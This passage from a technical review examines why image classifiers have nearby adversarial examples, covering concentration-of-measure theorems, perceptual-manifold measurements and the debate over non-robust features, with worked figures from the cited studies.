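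The preference for averages depends on the type of hidden unit. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal proved that gradient descent finds robust networks for similar clustered data if the units raise the ReLU's output to a power. A rough count of weights suggests why. If a class has 100 clusters at right angles, a unit that points at their average has a cosine of 1/10 with each centre. With ordinary ReLU units, the averaging unit needs a total weight of 10 to reach a score of 1 on every cluster, while 100 separate units, one for each cluster, need a total of 100. If a unit's response depends on the cube of the cosine, the averaging unit needs a weight of 1,000 and the separate units still need 100. Gradient descent's preference for small weights therefore does not always lead to a fragile network, even on the same data.

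### Where the mechanisms make different predictions

| Mechanism | Direction of perturbations | Effect of a stronger ℓ2 penalty | Transfer to another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tilting through overfitting | Directions in which images vary little, but not completely flat ones | Moves the boundary away, if it acts on pixel weights | Expected if both networks fit the same awkward images |
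| Dimpled manifold | Perpendicular to the manifold | Flattens the slope but makes the data harder to fit | Shamir and colleagues leave it open |
| Leftover starting weights | Perpendicular to the subspace that holds the data | Removes the slope gradually | Not expected if the starting weights differ |
| Averaging of examples or clusters | Along the difference between class sums, inside the span of the data | Little benefit expected, since small weights favour averaging | Expected if the class averages are similar |

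The directions are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images probably vary at least slightly in nearly every pixel direction, so a perturbation can lie in the span of the training set and still be perpendicular to the manifold at a particular image. Tilting predicts the shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues found, in which images differ little, but leftover weights can produce the same pattern if training has reduced them less in those directions.

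Transfer between networks is a better way to tell the mechanisms apart. In the split-half MNIST experiment, enlarged perturbations made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half of the data. Neither random starting weights nor overfitting to particular mislabelled images can explain this. Averaging can explain it, because two large random halves of a dataset have almost the same class averages. But a perturbation built from class averages should look like a blurred difference between typical images, whereas the perturbations that fool ImageNet networks look like fine-grained noise.

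Training pairs of networks would test this more directly. If leftover weights are the main cause, two networks that start from the same random weights but learn from different images should share more adversarial perturbations than two that start from different weights but learn from the same images. If averaging is the main cause, changing the starting weights should have much less effect on how many they share.

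## Whether high dimension makes nearby errors unavoidable

The mechanisms in the previous section all depend on how training sets a network's weights. In 2018, several groups of researchers argued that training may have little to do with why adversarial examples exist. They proved that, for some kinds of high-dimensional data, any classifier that makes even a few errors has an error close to almost every input. The proofs use no property of neural networks, so they would also apply to a person. Researchers don't yet know whether natural images meet the proofs' assumptions.

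### One percent of errors under a Gaussian

Suppose an input is a list of d independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a standard Gaussian distribution), and a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the other inputs can be from those errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, build their proofs on it. If a set of inputs has probability Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the share of a bell curve below a, then the set of all inputs within a distance η of it has probability at least

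Φ(a + η).

1. The errors have probability 0.01, and Φ(−2.33) = 0.01, so a = −2.33.
2. With η = 2.33, the inequality gives Φ(0), so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error.
3. With η = 4.65, it gives Φ(2.33), so at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error.

The distance of 2.33 is the same for any dimension d, but it becomes smaller relative to a typical input as d grows. The square of each input value averages 1, so a typical input has length about √d. When d is 1, a change of 2.33 is more than twice the length of a typical input. When d is 3,072, the typical length is about 55, and the same change is about 4% of it.

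The inequality is exact when the errors are the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, for example those whose first value is below −2.33. No other arrangement keeps errors further from the other inputs. If the errors were instead the longest 1% of inputs, half of all inputs would lie within about 1.65 of an error, because the lengths of Gaussian inputs hardly vary in high dimensions.

A lower error rate helps very little. With one error in a million, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error, and with one in 10^12, half lie within 7.03, or 13% of the typical length. Nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not extremely small, an effect mathematicians call *concentration of measure*.

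### Other distributions with the same property

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that the only fact the argument needs about the data is α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

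The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group containing at least half of all inputs lies further than b from every error. By the definition of α, at most a share α(b) of all inputs lie further than b from the group. The errors make up a larger share than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of a member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is useful when α(b) falls quickly as b grows. It does so for any data made up of independent values, if distance is the number of values changed. If each input has 3,072 independent values and a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, an attacker could cause an error on half of all inputs by changing at most 128 values in each. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether α(b) also falls quickly for natural images.

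Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version for the unit cube, where images actually lie. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds U times that of uniform static, and that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

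1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

In any dimension, if U is 1, 99.97% of images lie within distance 1 of an error. For comparison, the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube has length 55. The formula also holds for ℓ∞ distance, but it guarantees nothing at the usual budget of 8/255.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi instead assume that the images come from a generator, a function that turns d Gaussian numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a step of length t in its input changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the images, then for at least 83% of them, some change of length at most 2L changes the label. If the images have a typical length of about √d, like the generator's inputs, this change is small relative to the image when L is much smaller than √d.

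Their version of the theorem also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and no class makes up more than 45% of the total. Then for at least 73% of images, some change of length at most 2L fools both classifiers. This is because the inputs that both classifiers place outside a given class still make up at least half the probability, so nearly every member of the class lies close to one of those inputs.

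### Two concentric spheres

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a problem with an obvious perfect solution. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one for each class. The radii are 1 and 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019). A classifier that separates the classes at a distance of 1.15 from the centre makes no errors, and every input is 0.15 from the decision boundary.

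Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest error at a given error rate, whatever the model. The average distance is largest when all the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the inner sphere starts only 0.042 from the equator, so half of all inputs lie within about 0.042 of an error. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance is about 0.086, and a test on a million random inputs could easily find no errors. For half of the inputs to be at least 0.15 from any error, the error rate must be below one in 10^16.

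High dimension therefore does not rule out a robust classifier here, but it lets a tiny flaw in a learned classifier affect almost every point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature that gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack, but reports that adversarially training standard networks on this problem was extremely difficult in high dimension. The nearest-neighbour rule also fails. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so an outer point's nearest neighbour usually has the wrong label.

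### Errors in noise

Adding Gaussian noise to a single image produces a Gaussian distribution, whatever the distribution of natural images. The isoperimetric inequality then holds exactly, apart from the limits on pixel values. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23, while the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.5.

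The inequality applies to typical noisy copies, not to the original image at the centre of the noise. But if the boundary near the original is flat, the error nearest to the original is also exactly 0.23 away. This distance is the same quantity as the radius that Cohen and colleagues certify for a smoothed classifier.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues connected the two kinds of error in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Salvatore and colleagues cite the paper among the theories that trace adversarial examples to non-zero test error. According to the formula, a network would have to reduce its error rate on noisy copies from one in a hundred to one in a million to double the distance, from 0.23 to about 0.47. A network can therefore do very well in an ordinary noise test and still have errors close to most of the noisy images.

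In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study a model in which a small, deliberately chosen change can make the classifier mislabel nearly any input, but random changes almost never do. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the two centres, which are close together. For example, the centres could be 0.1 apart in 3,072 dimensions, with points distributed uniformly in each ball.

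1. Although the balls overlap almost completely, most of a ball's volume lies very close to the plane through its centre. The distance to the boundary averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the classifier mislabels only 0.28% of points.
2. A change of length 0.1, aimed straight at the boundary, causes an error on 99.7% of points.
3. A random change of the same length moves a point only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary. The error rate rises from 0.28% to 0.29%.

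Sutton and colleagues extend these results to other distributions and to moderately curved boundaries. They also construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random changes then reveal the weakness. The effect therefore requires a margin that is small, but not so small that random changes cross the boundary.

They trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. An attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes, up to a set multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. With a limit of five times that length, random changes caused an error on 2.6% of the images, and with a limit of ten times, on 41%. For ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the figure was 2.5% with a limit of ten times.

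Random changes would succeed even less often if the boundary were flat. By the √d argument, 2,000 random changes of ten times the margin would then find an error for only about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images. The observed 41% could mean that the attack overestimated the margin by about 60%, which would make each random change sixteen times the true margin. It could also mean that the boundary is close in many directions, as Paiton and colleagues found.

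Sutton and colleagues explain why random testing misses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby, because they assume from the start that the two class centres are close enough for the classes to overlap. Measured distances between real images of different classes show no sign of such an overlap.

### How spread out natural images are

Certified classifiers offer a direct test of whether natural images meet the theorems' assumptions. If pixel values were independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a classifier that mislabels 33% of images would have an error within 0.5 of at least 94% of them, leaving at most 6% safe. But one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet networks had an error rate of 33% and certified 49% of test images at that radius. Another certified 12% at a radius of 3, where the Gaussian assumption would leave fewer than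 one image in 10^33 safe. Natural images are therefore nowhere near as spread out as independent Gaussian pixels.

The reason is that pixel values are strongly correlated. If they were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a CIFAR-10 image would have a total variance of 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192, spread evenly over all directions. If the same variance were confined to ten directions, roughly the number the variance-based estimate gives for a natural class, the standard deviation along each would be √19.2, or about 4.4. For a classifier with 5% errors, the isoperimetric guarantee is that half of all images lie within 1.64 standard deviations of an error. That distance is 0.41 in the first case and 7.2 in the second. The median distance to the boundary in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is between 0.1 and 0.25, so concentration of measure on the data explains very little of this closeness.

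The theorem also guarantees errors only among the images that the distribution can produce. If all the variance is in ten directions, it guarantees nothing about the other 3,062, but attacks on real networks can change an image in any of them.

The density bound of Shafahi and colleagues weakens in the same way. If each pixel value in a class were confined to half of its range, the maximum density, U, would be at least 2^3072 times that of uniform static. The distance within which the theorem guarantees an error would then grow from about 1 to about 18, which is most of the distance between two images of random static (typically about 22.6). If the images lay exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee.

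Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little uniform noise to each pixel thickens the manifold, and the theorem can then be applied to the thickened set. But that set still has a tiny volume. Suppose the noise is at most 8/255 and the thickened images of a class fit inside 10^1000 cubes with sides of 32/255, far more cubes than a 20-dimensional manifold should need. The density would still be so high that the theorem would guarantee an error only within a distance of about 25.

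They accept that such concentrated classes can be relatively safe, and tested this by enlarging MNIST digits. Replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². A classifier for the original digits also works on the enlarged ones if it first averages each block, and averaging shrinks any ℓ2 change by a factor of at least b. The best possible classifier therefore withstands changes b times as large on the enlarged digits, whose own ℓ2 norms are also b times as large. Adversarially trained networks came close to this prediction, withstanding changes about twice as large each time the image's width doubled.

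Another comparison used images of almost the same dimension. Enlarged 56 × 56 digits have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to image complexity, meaning that photographs of a class are more spread out than digits. Their theorem predicts that more spread-out classes are easier to fool, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from a fundamental limit and how much from networks learning photographs less well.

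Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi estimated the limit for real networks in 2018. They trained a generator with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers on the images. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a percentage of the typical length. The first row covers changes to the generator's 100 inputs, and the second covers changes that lead to another image the generator can produce:

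| Kind of change | Limit for any classifier | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the generator's inputs | 1.6% | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| To another generated image | 10% | 0.48% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Any change to the pixels | 10% | 0.023% | 0.020% | 0.20% |

The limit on robustness in the first row follows from the Gaussian inequality alone, and the networks come within a factor of about four to six of it. In pixel space, the ordinary networks had less than 1/400 of the robustness the theorem allows. Adversarial training made the network about ten times as robust, which still left it at 1/50 of the limit. The pixel-space limit is probably too high, because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

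High dimension also does not make the large difference between the last two rows unavoidable. A classifier can be modified to replace any input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then label that image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove that if the original classifier withstands changes of length r that lead to other generated images, the modified one withstands any change shorter than r/2. The modification is hard to compute for a real network, but the proof shows that extreme fragility off the manifold is avoidable in principle.

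Human vision gives another reason to doubt the premise. The theorems hold for any rule that assigns labels, so if natural images came from a smooth generator with very many inputs, small changes would fool people on most of them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that if people do resist small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) likewise argue that data concentrated in a small part of the space can permit robust classifiers. This sense of "concentrated" differs from concentration of measure, which is strongest when the data are spread over many directions.

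*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) describes the data by a probability distribution on a manifold, without assuming that images fill the cube. Each image x on the manifold has an escape energy φ(x), the smallest change needed to reach the decision boundary by a permitted path. This change can be measured by ordinary distance or in another way. The images with φ(x) ≤ δ form the escape set at energy δ, and the probability of this set is the share of images at risk from changes of size up to δ.

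The concentration theorems bound this quantity from below, while Huang studies how it grows with δ for a given manifold and boundary. He also distinguishes whether a short path exists from whether a particular attack can find it. The framework describes what one would have to measure to settle the question for natural images, but its general laws do not supply those measurements.

### Perceptual manifolds

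Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but they attribute the high dimension to the network instead of to pixel space or the data. A network's *perceptual manifold* for a class is the set of all inputs that it assigns to that class with high confidence (above 90% for CIFAR-10). They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to it.

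To sample the set, they start from random static, with each value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They repeatedly adjust the image to raise the network's confidence in the class, and stop as soon as it passes 90%. They then measure how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

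The participation ratio is exactly k when variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for the natural images of a class it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

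To connect dimension with distance, they model the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre and the image are both random points in the unit cube. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term comes from the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks. Each adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, the same as between two images of random static. Within the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. In the simulation, the radii ranged from 6 to 30, and the reported squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

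The model shows that dimension can matter, but its distances are much larger than the ones that make networks fragile. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a boundary within 0.25 of almost every image. Even a very large ellipsoid that spans 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions would be about 1.4 away on average, because of the 12 it lacks. Size matters as much as dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 would be about 21.6 from a typical image, nearly as far as a single point would be.

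Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. First, networks with higher robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, which is still far above the value of 10 for natural images. Second, random static should be farther from manifolds of lower dimension. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet.

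The relationship is loose for some networks. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become considerably more robust overall while at least one of its perceptual manifolds remains almost full-dimensional. Salvatore and colleagues do not give this network's robust accuracy for frogs alone, which might be lower.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, which gives a natural photograph of a cat a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and gives static about 0.25. They required a similarity of 0.6. At CLIP's full image size, the participation ratio was over 135,000 for descriptions of real scenes, compared with about 20 for photographs of those scenes. The string of random letters mentioned earlier again matched the real descriptions, so the dimension does not depend on whether the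 text means anything. The samples for both kinds of text looked like noise to a person.

### What the starting noise contributes

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has the full number of dimensions, even a robust network's. If an image has a confidence above 90%, so does every image in a small ball around it, by the same continuity argument that rules out dense errors. The participation ratio instead measures the spread of the samples, which depends on where the searches begin and how far they go.

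The searches begin at random static, which is almost full-dimensional. At CIFAR-10 size, a million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of sampling error. The ordinary network's ratio was about 3,060. At ImageNet size, a million static images would have a ratio of about 131,000, and the ordinary ResNet-50's was over 130,000. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the search stops near its starting point and the samples remain mostly static.

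Other measurements in the appendices support the same conclusion. For ordinary networks, the samples' variance along most principal directions was close to 0.1, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction for uniform static. The samples also had equal power at all spatial frequencies, as static does, whereas natural images have much more power at low frequencies.

The high dimension of ordinary networks may therefore be a consequence of their fragility rather than its cause. It takes a larger change to make a robust network confident, so the search replaces more of the static with structure, and the measured dimension falls. The correlation across the 18 networks does not settle which causes the other. The dimension and the distance come from the same searches, so the second prediction is not an independent check on the first.

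An appendix partly addresses the choice of starting point. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the searches from natural images of other classes and measured the distance to the perceptual manifold for "truck". Across the networks, these distances correlated strongly with those from static and were slightly shorter, so the manifold is close to these images as well as to static. But they don't report dimensions for these searches, and the starting point should affect dimension most. If a search starts from photographs and barely changes them, the resulting samples should vary about as little as photographs do. The same ordinary network could then have a measured dimension of about 3,060 from static but only in the tens from photographs.

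The starting noise cannot explain the result for robust networks. Their searches began from the same noise, yet the participation ratio fell to about 250, so the networks' gradients must have removed most of the original variation. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals to a person, and their participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Because the searches began from noise and not from pictures of animals, this is independent evidence that such networks have learned some of the structure people see.

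The resemblance is limited, because the main directions in which the robust networks' samples varied were barely closer to those of natural images than expected by chance. To test whether ordinary networks really have larger perceptual manifolds or only shorter searches, researchers could measure dimension by starting searches from both static and photographs and running them until the results no longer depend on the starting image.

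## Predictive patterns that people do not use

The explanations so far attribute a nearby decision boundary to defects in training, sparse data or high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that it can also result from learning well. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label on new images as well as on the training set. People do not use these patterns, but ordinary training does not discourage a network from relying on them, and an attacker can reverse them with a very small change.

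### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

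E[inf y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf stands for the lowest value an attacker can reach with any change δ within the perturbation budget. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition even for γ = 0. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose each input has only two values. In class y, the first value averages y with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1y with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can lower the first figure to 0.53 or the second to −1.34. The second value predicts the class better, but it is non-robust because 0.25 is large compared with its natural variation.

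The most accurate classifier for this problem takes the sign of x₁ + 40x₂. It classifies 98.7% of inputs correctly, but only 1.3% under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 84.1% right, and 77.3% under attack. More data would not make the accurate classifier robust, because it is already the best possible classifier for ordinary inputs. Its boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data vary little, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new inputs instead of fitting a few difficult training examples.

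Ilyas and colleagues analyse problems of this kind with two Gaussian classes. They prove that adversarial training learns the correct class averages but overestimates the variance of the data, by the largest proportion in the directions where the variance is smallest. The resulting classifier relies less on those directions, even though they help it classify ordinary inputs.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

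The main experiment tests whether perturbations of real photographs contain patterns that predict the label:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and perturb the image towards that class, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
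4. Train a new network on this set in the usual way, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones, with a budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images:

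| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more demanding test. In its training set, the visible shape of a cat always goes with the label "deer", so a network that learned the shape would call clean test cats "deer" and score close to zero, below the 10% expected from guessing. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that identifies cats in photographs neither network had seen.

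This shows that some of the perturbations found by a standard attack carry patterns that generalise, but not that all adversarial perturbations do. The same team's *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) lists "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims the team had not intended to make. The team uses "bug" to mean a network's sensitivity to a pattern that has nothing to do with the class in natural images. A training set built entirely from bugs would teach a new network nothing useful about natural images, so bugs alone cannot explain the result.

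### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, removing those features from the training data should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to x. They then gave the adjusted image the same label as x. The features this network uses therefore match the label, while everything else comes from an unrelated image and should not predict the label.

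They built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way, with an ordinary network as the filter. The table compares networks trained on each set, using CIFAR-10 test images and ℓ2 attacks:

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
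| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced networks with some robustness, even with architectures other than the one used as the filter. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not due entirely to the optimiser or a component of the network, since changing only the data made the network more robust. However, the robust dataset was itself a product of adversarial training, and ordinary training on it recovered less than a third of that method's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

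### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two networks trained on the same task are likely to find many of the same predictive patterns. If an attacker reverses such a pattern to fool one network, the change should also fool the other. This would explain why adversarial examples transferred between networks in the split-half MNIST experiment. It would also explain why enlarging the perturbations increased transfer, since two networks may give the same pattern different weights, and a change just large enough to fool one can be too small to fool the other.

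Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50, and separately measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from the perturbed images. Five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons. Still, neither leftover starting weights nor overfitting to particular images would lead us to expect this relationship.

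### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

A network trained on the relabelled images might classify clean images correctly without using non-robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random labels, cats have a value of 1.1 if relabelled "cat" and 0.9 if relabelled "dog", while dogs have −0.9 and −1.1 respectively. Images labelled "cat" average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a network can learn the robust feature from this small difference and classify every clean image correctly. If all cats are instead relabelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", images labelled "dog" average 0.9 and those labelled "cat" average −0.9, so a network that learns the feature from them gets every clean image wrong.

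Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule set. Robust features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the main experiment, and their share could be larger than his result suggests, because he tested only linear features. He found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to rule this out.

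Networks can learn from wrong labels even without perturbed images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) explains this as distillation, in which a new network learns from a trained network's answers. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

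Engstrom and colleagues accept that a kind of distillation takes place, but say that the new network learns features from the first one. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. The reply is convincing up to a point, because the test images were new to both networks and only something that generalises could help with them. But Wallace's errors can contain visible clues such as the green background, so his experiments provide little evidence about non-robust features in particular. The fixed-rule set is still better evidence for non-robust features, because its visible clues point to the wrong class.

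### Adversarial examples with no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten and y is the true class. It looks for an image that f assigns to the target class while the other ten still label it correctly.

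He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. The last two columns of the table show how often a new network trained on the relabelled images gave clean test images their true label, and how often it gave them the next label on the list. A network that learned from visible shapes would be expected to give the next label.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | New network gives true label | New network gives next label |
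|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the network they were built to attack almost every time, but they rarely fooled a new network, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. An attacker can therefore find bugs specific to one network close to ordinary images, although a standard attack tends to find predictive features.

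Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result and replied that their thesis requires only that useful non-robust features exist, which would remain true even if every bug were fixed. They noted that the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account of transfer predicts. They also reported that networks trained on their own fixed-rule set followed the perturbations more often than the visible shapes. Nakkiran's results with a standard ℓ2 attack were similar, but with his standard ℓ∞ attack the new network followed the visible shapes more often, so which of the two a network mainly follows depends on the attack.

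Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here, overfitting to wrong labels is enough to cause adversarial examples, much as it tilted the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white problem.

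### Whether the patterns help under other training objectives

A feature can predict labels without being much use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, as the features people use do. They tried supervised training and three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling, which trains it to remove noise.

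Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then trained networks on each version using four training methods. They tested what the networks had learned by fitting a linear classifier to their internal features, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained when the same training method used the original images. For contrastive learning, the ratio was 0.791 with the robust images, the lowest of the four methods, and 0.433 with the non-robust ones. The lowest ratio with the non-robust images was 0.307. Adversarial examples made for networks trained with one method also rarely transferred to networks trained with another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, much like a meaningless mark added to every image of a class.

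The two groups mean different things by "useful". Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature correlate with the label in natural data. Li and colleagues agree that networks trained with labels learn well from the non-robust images. Engstrom and colleagues said in 2019 that perhaps only some architectures can learn these features, and the same could be true of training methods.

Li and colleagues' method of making images may also exaggerate the difference. They kept only the features that a supervised network uses, and the sample images they show started from random noise instead of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a non-robust dataset made from noise gave only 45.60% accuracy even with supervised training, against 87.68% for one made from photographs. They suggested that the noise-based images differ too much from natural ones. The finding about transfer does not depend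 on these images, and it suggests that shared features explain transfer mainly between networks trained in similar ways.

### How the mix changes with perturbation size

If an attacker can exploit both features and bugs, a natural next step is to measure how often an ordinary attack uses each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, did this with an ensemble. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and method but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. They then calculated

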